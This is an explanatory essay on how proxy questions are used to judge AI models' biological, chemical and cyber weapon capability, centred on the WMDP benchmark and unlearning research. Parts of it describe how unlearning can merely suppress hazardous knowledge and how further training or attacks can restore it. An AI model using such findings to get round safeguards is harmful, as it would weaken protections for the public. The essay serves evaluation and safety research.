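# Proxy questions as evidence of hazardous capability

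## Proxy questions, capability and uplift

Before a large AI model is released, developers and outside testers try to find out whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. They can seldom test this directly, so they ask the model *proxy questions*, which are safe to ask and on which they think performance tracks performance on the dangerous task. These might be about ordinary virology or a single harmless step in a laboratory procedure. From the answers, evaluators infer how much the model would help with the dangerous task. It is hard to make a proxy question both safe and informative. Evaluators learn almost nothing about weapons from a safe question about school biology. They would learn far more from a question that closely followed a weapon-maker's work, but it might be dangerous even to write down.

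### Why evaluators avoid the real task

A direct experiment would give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, ask both to build the weapon, and count the successes. Nobody can run it, because the attempt would be a crime and a success would be a catastrophe. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend safe proxy tasks in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper on measuring what people can do with AI. They also warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task.

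Legal restrictions can obstruct an evaluation well before any hands-on work begins. An evaluator needs the correct answer to mark a response, and for nuclear weapons that answer may be a state secret. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, the company plans to consult the US government on nuclear and radiological capabilities, allowing for "the complexity of classified information handling".

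The test itself can also spread harmful information. A set of questions that follows the route to a weapon step by step, with an answer key attached, contains much of what an instruction manual would. SecureBio, a non-profit that writes biology tests for AI models, describes a trade-off in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. The closer a test comes to a specific threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private, but a private test gets less outside scrutiny. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that even reports on such tests may draw attention to ways of misusing AI. OpenAI acted on a similar worry in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI had invited two experts in pandemic science to see whether its GPT-6.2 Astra model would give them ideas for new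 biological threats, and that it published their overall verdict, that the model was weak at this, but not their specific findings.

Evaluators often use only test questions, even where a harmless trial with human participants is possible, because trials cost much more. SecureBio estimates that developing a set of questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a human trial large enough to give a clear result costs millions. Such a trial can also take months, and a new model may be released before the results are ready.

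Proxy questions are a plausible way to test for hazardous capability because dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. A test of ordinary biology therefore probably provides some evidence of weapons-related knowledge. For the same reason, a developer would also hope for a high score from a good research assistant.

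### The terms, worked on a radio

Suppose the feared event is a complete beginner building a working radio receiver, and evaluators are not allowed to build one or ask a model how to. They can still ask about electronics. They could ask about a *precursor*, knowledge that comes before the forbidden knowledge, such as how voltage, current and resistance relate. They could ask about a *neighbour*, a task that shares many of the same parts and skills, such as building a guitar amplifier. Or they could ask about a *component*, one part of the forbidden task itself, such as what capacitance will tune a 200-microhenry coil to one megahertz (about 127 picofarads). Correct answers to all three would be some evidence of capability, but they wouldn't show that a beginner could build a working receiver with the model's help.

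A *hazardous capability* is the ability of a model, alone or with a user, to bring a seriously harmful task to completion. The important word is "completion". In the radio case it means a set on the bench that picks up a station, and a model that can handle every stage except the soldering does not have the capability by itself. (Paired with a user who can solder, it might.)

*Uplift* is how much better a person does with the model than with the best resources available without it, usually the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio:

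U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

Suppose 5 of 20 beginners make a working radio using the internet, while 10 of another 20 succeed using the internet and the model. Then U = 2. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that as a warning flag because the model seems to have enabled something people couldn't do without it. But U is also 2 when the success rate rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. And if each person in a group of 20 has a 5% chance of succeeding unaided, there is about a 36% chance that nobody will succeed, so an infinite ratio may only reflect a small sample. The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, so measured uplift does not shrink merely because last year's chatbot is now in common use.

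A *threat model* states who would attack, with what means and by which steps. For the radio, it might describe a person with no training, a soldering iron, a small budget for parts and one free weekend, working from a published circuit. If that person were instead a retired television repairer, the AI model might give hardly any uplift, because he could have built the radio anyway.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which stronger safeguards are required. An example is "The model can help an untrained person build a working radio in a weekend." OpenAI words its thresholds similarly, as things that a model could help someone do or could do on its own. Such a threshold describes an outcome in the world, whereas the result of a proxy test is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Somebody has to decide which percentage corresponds to which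 outcome, because there is no formula for converting between them.

*Elicitation* is an evaluator's or user's effort to get a model's best performance. An evaluator might ask the capacitor question once, with no aids, or give the model a calculator, a parts catalogue and ten attempts, which will usually produce a higher score. SecureBio treats test scores as typically *lower* bounds on what a model can do, since a determined user may well put in more effort than evaluators do in a standard test.

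### Knowing, doing and the risk of an attack

These terms make it easier to distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that the model knows something, that a person with the model can do something, and that the risk of an attack has risen.

Figures from virology show how far apart the first two can be. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 feature, leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with the help of AI models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. These numbers come from separate studies, and probably from different models, so the gap between the novices' and the models' scores is only a rough guide. If "knows" means that a model reliably produces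 correct answers, the models know more than the experts on this test, and the novices who consulted models got only part of the benefit.

The same feature describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal experience of biology attempted hands-on laboratory tasks. Four of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with the internet alone. So AI models scored highly on written questions but gave no significant uplift in the laboratory. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for later models. But it does show that claims of uplift need evidence beyond high scores on written questions.

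The third claim goes further still, because risk also depends on intent, access and safeguards. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, observes in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely also have the expertise and resources. But if attacks are rare because few people have both the motive and the skill, a model that supplies the skill weakens that protection.

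Access covers both materials and the model itself. The radio-builder, for example, needs somebody to sell her a coil. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to their models' more advanced capabilities. A safeguard may also block a user's request for help. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, argues that knowledge scores alone overstate risk, because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them. Refusal rates alone understate risk, because a model that refuses most requests may give usable help on the few it answers. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the knowledge scores leave out every question that the model refused, so they measure what the model can answer rather than what an ordinary user would get from the released product. Some defences have nothing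 to do with AI companies, and NIST, the US standards agency, includes society's defensive measures in its draft guidance on misuse risk.

### From fact questions to human trials

Evaluators can choose from a range of tests, some much closer to the dangerous task than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has published a taxonomy that sorts biological tests by method and by domain (the ability under test).

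There are three main methods. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, so it is easy to repeat on many models. In a *red-team exercise*, people play the adversary and try to get harmful help from the model over a conversation. A *controlled study* compares people who have the model with people who have other resources, often assigning them at random. Only this method measures uplift.

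The Forum's four domains range from general science to independent action. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the radio, and the last row adds the human trial, which the Forum classes as a method.

| Kind of evaluation | What evaluators want to find out | Radio counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Does the model have general facts and concepts? | What does a capacitor do? |
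| Scientific reasoning | Can it work through research problems of several steps, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph? | Why does this amplifier distort the sound, given these measurements? |
| Hazardous knowledge | Can it supply the detailed knowledge for a particular step of the harmful process? | Which coil and capacitor belong in the forbidden receiver? |
| Automated processes | Can it carry out steps itself, and not merely describe them? | Design the circuit in a simulator and order the parts |
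| Human trial | Do people achieve more with the model than without it? | Can beginners build a working set? |

The Forum divides the making of a biological threat into six stages, from the first idea to the amplification of the harm afterwards. A question about hazardous knowledge typically bears on one stage. The public examples the Forum lists include the WMDP benchmark, a widely used set of proxy questions. The Forum also distinguishes *safeguard evaluations*, which test what still gets through once protections are in place. Evaluators run many of the other tests before adding protections, to see everything the model can do.

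Testers now usually combine several kinds of test. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, SecureBio used knowledge benchmarks with expert scores for comparison, a test of refusals, and manual questioning by virologists. It also used agent tasks, in which the model works through a long job with software tools. In one, the model had to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. OpenAI's own documentation, as quoted by Turner, describes a simulated laboratory in which the model had to plan and carry out several weeks' worth of work on three benign organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. Although this is about as elaborate as a proxy gets without a physical laboratory, OpenAI states that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

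The methods further down the table also rely on proxies. A human trial has to use a harmless stand-in, so its organisers still have to argue that the results apply to the hazardous task. Test scores can also mislead in either direction. Weak elicitation makes a score too low, as SecureBio stresses, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice. Both errors can affect the same test, because a model that could have answered more of the questions may still give answers that are worth less to a user than the score suggests.

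### The four links

To get from "the model answered correctly" to "the model could enable an attack", four things have to hold.

1. *Answer to knowledge.* The right answer has to come from knowledge that the model can use elsewhere, and not from a lucky guess, a clue in the wording or a memory of that very question. A model that picks "127 picofarads" from a list of four should also be able to find the value for a different coil.

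2. *Steps to whole.* Ability on separate steps has to add up to ability on the complete task. Someone must put the steps in order, notice when one has gone wrong and make the results fit together. A tuning circuit and an amplifier that each work on their own can still make a silent radio.

3. *Model to user.* What the model can produce has to reach the person. The beginner must ask a useful question, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one. Where the model acts by itself as an agent, this link matters much less.

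4. *Text to physical work.* Written instructions have to turn into a result in the material world, through hands, equipment and materials. A cyberattack mostly skips this link, since the code is the work. In biology it can fail for more than one reason: Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back over the records of the 153-person trial and found that wrong advice from the models, as well as inexperience at the bench, probably held the participants back.

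## How proxy questions are chosen: the WMDP benchmark

Whether any of these links holds depends partly on which questions evaluators ask. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a good example of how people select questions, because its makers published both the questions and the reasons for choosing them.

When Li, Pan and colleagues began work on *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), most tests of dangerous capability were private, and each covered a few specific routes to a weapon. They thought that a model that failed on those routes might still be dangerous on others, and that outside researchers could hardly reduce a danger they had no way to measure. They wanted a public test that a computer could mark. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran the project with the data company Scale AI. Academics and technical consultants wrote the test, at a cost of more than $200,000.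 The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*. The version that Li and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2024 had 3,668, each with four possible answers.

The paper's scores are out of date because the strongest model in it is GPT-4. But researchers still use the questions, and much of the reasoning behind them applies to newer tests.

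### From threat models to questions

The writers started with threat models and then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. In biology, the stages run from an idea, through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning, to release. The four cybersecurity stages are studying the target, finding a weakness and preparing to use it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. The chemical stages run from obtaining materials to deploying the weapon. For the forbidden radio, the stages might be choosing a circuit, buying the parts, soldering them and finding out why the radio makes no sound, with some questions for each.

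The benchmark has 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, spread very unevenly over the stages. In cybersecurity, 1,242 questions concern finding a weakness and preparing to use it, while only 20 concern studying the target. Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because they judged that finding a weakness is often the hardest part of an attack and one where AI might help a lot. In biology, they limited questions about the last stage, release, because they thought new ones would be too sensitive.

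These decisions affect what a WMDP score means. The score is an average over questions, so a model that got every question about studying the target wrong would lose only about one percentage point on the cybersecurity part. Safety-minded authors also tend to leave out the questions whose answers would be most revealing.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Specialists also flagged questions they thought sensitive, and the team dropped them all. For biology and chemistry, two further experts judged every question for sensitivity, and outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept for an experiment.

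### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red levels of hazard. Green is general science that everyone should be able to ask about. Red is knowledge that would directly help someone cause mass harm. WMDP's questions come from the yellow level, which is specialised knowledge that is related to the red level but that they judge safe to publish. In the radio example, green would include the fact that a battery supplies current, yellow would include how an amplifier stage works, and red would be the full plans for a receiver.

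The design depends on yellow and red knowledge going together, so that a model with much of one usually has much of the other. It also helps if yellow knowledge can be separated from green, because the authors wanted developers to remove yellow knowledge from their models without also removing ordinary biology. For the same reason, they mostly chose questions about attack and left out questions about defence, such as laboratory safety procedures.

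A yellow question can test a precursor, a neighbour or a component of red knowledge, and each relation depends on a different assumption.

Choosing questions about precursors assumes that people have to learn one thing before another. For example, somebody who doesn't know how voltage relates to current can't design a radio receiver. Li and colleagues give an example from biology, where one line of research leads towards a more dangerous one, and argue that removing the earlier knowledge from a model would also remove much of what builds on it. This argument is stronger for an attacker who has to work something out than for one who copies a plan, since a beginner with a good enough plan can build a radio without understanding voltage.

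**Neighbours** are proxy questions whose link to hazardous knowledge is only statistical. You can build a radio without first building a guitar amplifier, but the same books teach both. Li and colleagues give the example of chemistry, where a single topic can contain questions that range from harmless to very sensitive. The writers collected questions from near the boundary, whose location is a matter of expert judgement. The statistical link can break if a developer treats the two kinds of knowledge differently, for example by training a model on every text about radios and none about amplifiers.

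Li and colleagues point out that a cyberweapon has several components, each of which its maker has to understand. Questions about these components are the most direct kind of proxy, because a correct answer does some of the attacker's work. The answer helps little, though, if it is easy to get elsewhere, as when any parts shop could tell a beginner which capacitor to buy. Many components of a cyberweapon are also used in ordinary software, so Li and colleagues tried to choose those with mainly offensive uses.

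A question can be more than one kind of proxy. The capacitor question is about a component of a receiver, but it is also a neighbour of the knowledge needed for a transmitter. The launch announcement refers to information that "correlates with" hazardous knowledge and doesn't mention precursors. Li and colleagues report scores by subject, not by kind of proxy, so their results can't show which kind tracks hazardous knowledge best.

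### What the authors warn about

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. But a model with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

The appendix also cautions that multiple-choice questions can reward memorised facts, and that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training. A right choice among four answers also doesn't show that the model would give a user timely and useful help. The appendix therefore suggests a modest role for high scores, which could flag a model for fuller evaluation, such as red-teaming with biosecurity experts.

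*The WMDP Benchmark* also addresses the objection that equipment and materials, rather than knowledge, are the real obstacle to a biological attack. It argues that automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier to obtain, and that some knowledge helps people get around equipment shortages. This seems a fair reason to measure knowledge.

### The 122 withheld questions

WMDP was also meant to measure *unlearning*, which is further training that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. The paper's only check of whether WMDP tracks knowledge more hazardous than what it tests used a model before and after unlearning.

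As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which one layer of the model passes on to the next. The authors' method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes these numbers for hazardous text and tries to leave them alone for everything else. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

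L = average of ‖new(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖new(t) − old(t)‖² over ordinary text

Here old(t) and new(t) are the activations for token t before and after the change, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to ordinary text. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless value, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. For biology, the hazardous text included the papers from which the writers had drawn their questions. The training did not use the questions themselves.

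Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. They also tested the model on 122 sensitive biology questions that they had withheld from publication. It scored about as well on these as on the published questions, both before and after unlearning, so they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

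This is evidence that performance transfers from one set of questions to another. The experts judged the withheld questions more dangerous than the published ones, yet the public score still gave a good idea of the private one. The model could also still answer multiple-choice questions, because its score stayed at 45.8% on WMDP's chemistry questions, which test knowledge the authors had not tried to remove.

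But the evidence is thin. It comes from one model, Zephyr-7B, tested before and after RMU. Li and colleagues also used RMU on two larger models, whose public scores fell similarly, but they report scores on the withheld questions only for Zephyr-7B. With 122 questions, chance alone can shift a score by eight or nine percentage points in either direction. The public and withheld questions also had the same format and came from the same writing project, so any clue in the wording that helped a model on one set would probably help it on the other.

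RMU also lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing. These are general exam questions, and Li and colleagues take the loss as a sign that the method "unlearns too much". Scores on an ordinary virology exam would therefore have fallen much as scores on the withheld questions did. So the experiment shows that WMDP-Bio and the withheld questions cover the same area of knowledge, but it gives little reason to think that WMDP measures the dangerous part of that area any better than a virology exam would.

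In the experiment, the model only answered questions. It did not plan a procedure or help a person with one, even on a harmless task. Yet Li and colleagues cite this experiment elsewhere in the paper when they write that they "empirically demonstrate" that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use". That claim goes well beyond the result, which is that a model that did worse on one set of questions also did worse on another. The claim may still be true, since a model that knows less virology is presumably less useful to an attacker. But to demonstrate it, they would have needed to compare how models with different WMDP scores perform on a task other than answering questions.

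### Low scores from ignorance and from unlearning

Suppose two beginners each get 25% on a quiz about radio tuning. One has never owned a book on electronics, and the other owns a good one, but somebody has glued the chapter on tuning shut. Their scores don't reflect their different chances of building a radio.

The same problem arises with a model that developers have trained to unlearn a benchmark's subject matter. In an ordinary model, proxy knowledge can be a sign of hazardous knowledge because both depend chiefly on the amount of expert text in the training data and the model's general ability. Unlearning directly targets knowledge related to the proxy questions, so the score can fall without an equal fall in whatever else the model knows or could work out. The paper's statement that a low score suggests missing knowledge is therefore more reliable for a model that nobody has trained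 to score low.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in their own models by training a simple classifier to pick out the right answers from the activations. It did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. But RMU alters only three of a model's layers, and they concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also report that further training could restore the lost cybersecurity score. The launch announcement was less careful, describing an earlier version of the method as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

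Later papers often interpret the score in this stronger way. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats WMDP accuracy as reflecting "whether the model has truly forgotten". *EvoMU* (2026) more cautiously says that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, but it uses the WMDP-Bio questions themselves as the material to forget and then measures forgetting by the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy. A low score is then even weaker evidence, because the training targeted the test itself and not just its subject.

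*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, provides the clearest comparison between ignorance and suppression. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on data without the documents that a filter had linked to WMDP-Bio's subject matter. The models trained on filtered data therefore never saw most of that material. The researchers then applied *circuit breaking* to a model trained on the full data. Like RMU, this method scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

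The filtered and circuit-broken models both scored low on the proxy questions. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, while filtering did slightly better when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on ordinary text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. Filtered models also took far longer to learn the material when the researchers deliberately tried to teach it to them.

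The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but could still read and use them. The circuit-broken models often failed even with the passage. What a low score predicts therefore depends on whether it comes from ignorance or suppression. Suppression did more to stop a model from using a text it was given, while ignorance was more durable. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can supply the text could also read it without the model, which limits the uplift. Their models were small and text-only, and they say that WMDP-Bio does not measure biorisk capability directly.

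Unlearning methods also differ from one another. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 of them and examined changes inside the models as well as the scores. Their main measure is how much a model's sensitivity to a given kind of text has shifted, parameter by parameter. They measured this shift for text on WMDP's topics, neighbouring text that the model should keep, and unrelated text. The table shows three methods applied to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The neighbouring exam subjects are virology, college biology and computer security.

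| Method | Fall in WMDP accuracy | Fall in neighbouring subjects | Internal shift, WMDP topics | Internal shift, neighbouring text | Internal shift, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% | 28% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 54% | 49% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| LoKU+FILA | 59% | 59% | 14.2% | 14.4% | 12.2% |

The three methods have fairly similar WMDP scores, but LoKU+FILA had damaged the model in general, so its low score reflects that damage more than any gain in safety. Adaptive-RMU harmed neighbouring subjects nearly as much as its target. Even RMU, the most selective of the 12 methods on this model, changed the model's internal representation of neighbouring text almost as much as that of the text it targeted. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that their measure can't show whether knowledge has gone, because a shift may mean removal, suppression or a new route to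 the same answer. Across the 12 methods, the internal measure of selectivity had essentially no correlation with the one based on accuracy.

Part of the untidiness may come from WMDP itself. *SHRED* (2026) looked for long words from each correct answer in the texts that developers use for unlearning. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A large share of the questions seems to depend on knowledge that isn't in those texts. Unlearning may still have worked on the texts it was given if a model's score on these questions stays up, while a drop in the score means the training has also affected knowledge outside them.

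*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models could infer an apparently erased encyclopaedic fact from related facts they still knew. For example, a model that has lost the answer "127 picofarads" but kept the formula for a tuned circuit can work it out again. This gives some support to using precursors as proxies, since it shows that they lead to further knowledge. It also means that failing one question is poor evidence that a model cannot work out the answer.

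Tests for knowledge that survives unlearning can mislead too. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about some fictional authors and found that it improved on questions about other fictional authors. Those other authors were invented after the model's release, so the improvement must have come from patterns in the questions. A score that rises during a test of unlearning may therefore partly reflect what the model learned from the test itself, and Feng and colleagues conclude that current methods can both overstate and understate success. The result from O'Brien and colleagues holds up well against this objection. Their filtered models had the same extra training on ordinary text and did not improve, so that text was probably not the source of the answers.

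The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters more once a developer no longer controls the model. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, argues that suppression may be enough in many deployments if the model no longer gives out the knowledge in expected use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can apply unlearning after all other training and monitor how people use the model. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, a case that Li and colleagues say their method does not address.

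## From a right answer to usable knowledge

After unlearning, a model can score low on a test but still have much of its knowledge. A model can also pick the right option on a question about a subject it hardly knows. How often this happens affects the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what people say it measures. A proxy test is supposed to measure knowledge the model could apply to problems that aren't written as quiz questions.

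### Guessing and clues in the options

Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers on WMDP and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its expected score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4s − 1)/3

Unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%. The formula gives estimated knowledge of 52% before and 8% after, so the raw score roughly halved while estimated knowledge fell by more than four-fifths. The correction is small near the top of the scale, where a score of 90% becomes 87%.

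The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know an answer is equally likely to pick any option. On WMDP, such a model can do much better than random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%. Under the formula, a score of 46% would imply knowing 28% of the answers, even though choosing the longest option requires no knowledge of biology. The longest option is probably right so often because writers add qualifications to make the correct answer strictly true and take less care over the wrong ones.

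The 2024 paper also found that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time. The researchers gave a small model, Gemma 2B, each question 24 times, once for every order of the four options. The model got 172 questions right in every order, which rules out luck. But it still got 39 of those right in every order when the researchers showed it only the options.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test on three larger models. With the questions hidden, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, whereas three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20. The researchers set those 405 aside as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. The table shows how three models did on each part, the last two of which O'Brien and colleagues trained themselves.

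| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% |
| Trained on full data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Trained on filtered data | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The last two rows suggest that the 405 shortcut questions measure some real knowledge as well as test-taking skill. Filtering out biology texts lowered the model's score by 24 percentage points on these questions and by only about 9 on the robust ones. The filtering should have made little difference if models needed only clues such as length to answer the shortcut questions. Models probably used real knowledge to answer some of them without seeing the question. For example, anyone who knows electronics can reject the option "a capacitor stores light" without reading what was asked. Throwing out all 405 questions therefore removes some good ones, and probably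 many of the easy ones too, which would lower every model's score for a reason unrelated to shortcuts.

Another remedy is to hide the options and score each answer by the probability the model assigns to it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the 1,076 questions that make sense without options, and Llama's score fell from 72% to 46.3%. This method stops a model from comparing the options, but it's also harder for a model that knows the fact, since a correct answer in unusual wording may get a low probability. Shortcuts alone therefore don't explain the whole fall.

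O'Brien and colleagues' most striking evidence of shortcuts comes from a failed experiment. Hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to acquire, they had a language model rewrite biology papers with false contents, then trained filtered models on the results. Scores on the proxy questions often went up, even though the models can't have learned correct facts from false ones. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

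WMDP's cybersecurity questions have similar faults. One asks what the "max_len" setting does in LibFuzzer, a tool for finding bugs in software, and the right answer is that it sets the maximum length of an input. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites this as a question whose answer a model can guess from the wording. The paper also examines 28 questions from a test of whether an attack could undo unlearning. On the 21 where the attack raised the model's accuracy, the longest option was right 52% of the time, compared with 14% on the other 7. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the knowledge such attacks seem to restore is only better guessing.

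### Leaked questions and searchable facts

WMDP's questions have been public since March 2024, and developers train models on huge amounts of web text, so a model may have seen the questions together with their answers. Researchers call this *contamination*. In the radio example, an evaluator could check for it by changing the coil to 300 microhenries. A model that has memorised "127 picofarads" will repeat that answer, while one that understands tuned circuits will answer about 84 picofarads.

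Contamination could also explain how models choose correct answers without seeing the questions, since a model might recognise the options from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 70B in their test because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP was released. It scored 54.7% from the options alone, the highest of the three models, so the clues must be in the options themselves. But nearly every model released in 2026 has training data from after WMDP's release, so a high score from one of them could include some memorised answers.

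A model that learned a fact from a research paper, rather than remembering it from a leaked question, does know something and can perhaps apply it elsewhere. But if the paper is free to read, an attacker could read it too. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. A model can know the answer to a quiz question and still save an attacker only a few minutes of searching online. To be evidence of usable knowledge, a proxy question should be hard to answer by searching as well as hard to guess.

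### The pull of general ability

More capable models tend to score higher on almost every test, so it is hard to tell whether a high score on a proxy test reflects anything specific to dangerous subjects.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how much WMDP scores overlap with general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, common sense and medical exams, and found the single scale along which the models differed most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's place on it as a measure of general capability. They then compared the models' order on this scale with their order on WMDP using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

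| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

(Ren and colleagues print these with minus signs because they count a higher WMDP score as less safe.) You could rank the models by WMDP-Bio score almost correctly knowing only how much computing power went into training each one.

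Ren and colleagues, several of whom work at the organisation that ran the WMDP project, take this to mean that models become more capable of helping to make weapons as they improve. That is plausible, but the correlations are equally consistent with WMDP mostly measuring general ability. The same paper describes GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as measuring little beyond general capability, and its correlation is 0.777, lower than any of WMDP's. By that standard, WMDP is also largely redundant for comparing ordinary models, though it does give separate information about a model that has been through unlearning.

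The models in the study ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest then available to download. Correlations tend to be high over such a wide range, just as height predicts reading ability well in a school with pupils aged five to eighteen. The correlation may be weaker among today's leading models. General ability still matters to risk, because a model that reasons well is more useful for nearly any project, including a harmful one. But if evaluators can predict a model's WMDP score from a general exam, they learn little from running WMDP. They would learn much more from a model that scored well above or below its predicted level.

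### Scores in 2026

In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. By mid-2025, most of these benchmarks had reached *saturation*, meaning that models score so near the top that the test can no longer distinguish between them. xAI published more recent scores in the summer of 2026, in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. It ran these tests without the safeguards that it uses in its products.

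| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Chem | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| BixBench (computational biology) | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| LAB-Bench, practical multiple-choice | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 87.0% | 79.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Biosecurity VCT (xAI's own) | 44.1% | 47.8% |

The newer model did slightly worse on WMDP-Bio, but with 1,273 questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of one percentage point. Yet the two models differ by nearly ten points on LAB-Bench's practical questions, which cover everyday laboratory and research skills. WMDP-Bio can't detect that kind of improvement, and it would also miss an improvement in something dangerous.

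WMDP's chemistry questions can still separate some models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Chem scores for several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scores range from 62.4% for Beam, the company's own model, to 78.2% for GLM-5.3, though differences in test-taking may account for some of this spread.

The WMDP-Cyber score rose by seven points between the two Grok models. The score on CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit real flaws in copies of web applications, rose from 35.2% to 39.8%. On CyberGym, which involves reproducing crashes and building working exploits for known flaws, it rose from 79.0% to 79.7%. The percentages come from different scales, so they are only roughly comparable. But a model can get much better at answering questions about cyberattacks without improving nearly as much at carrying them out.

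### LAB-Bench and the planted errors

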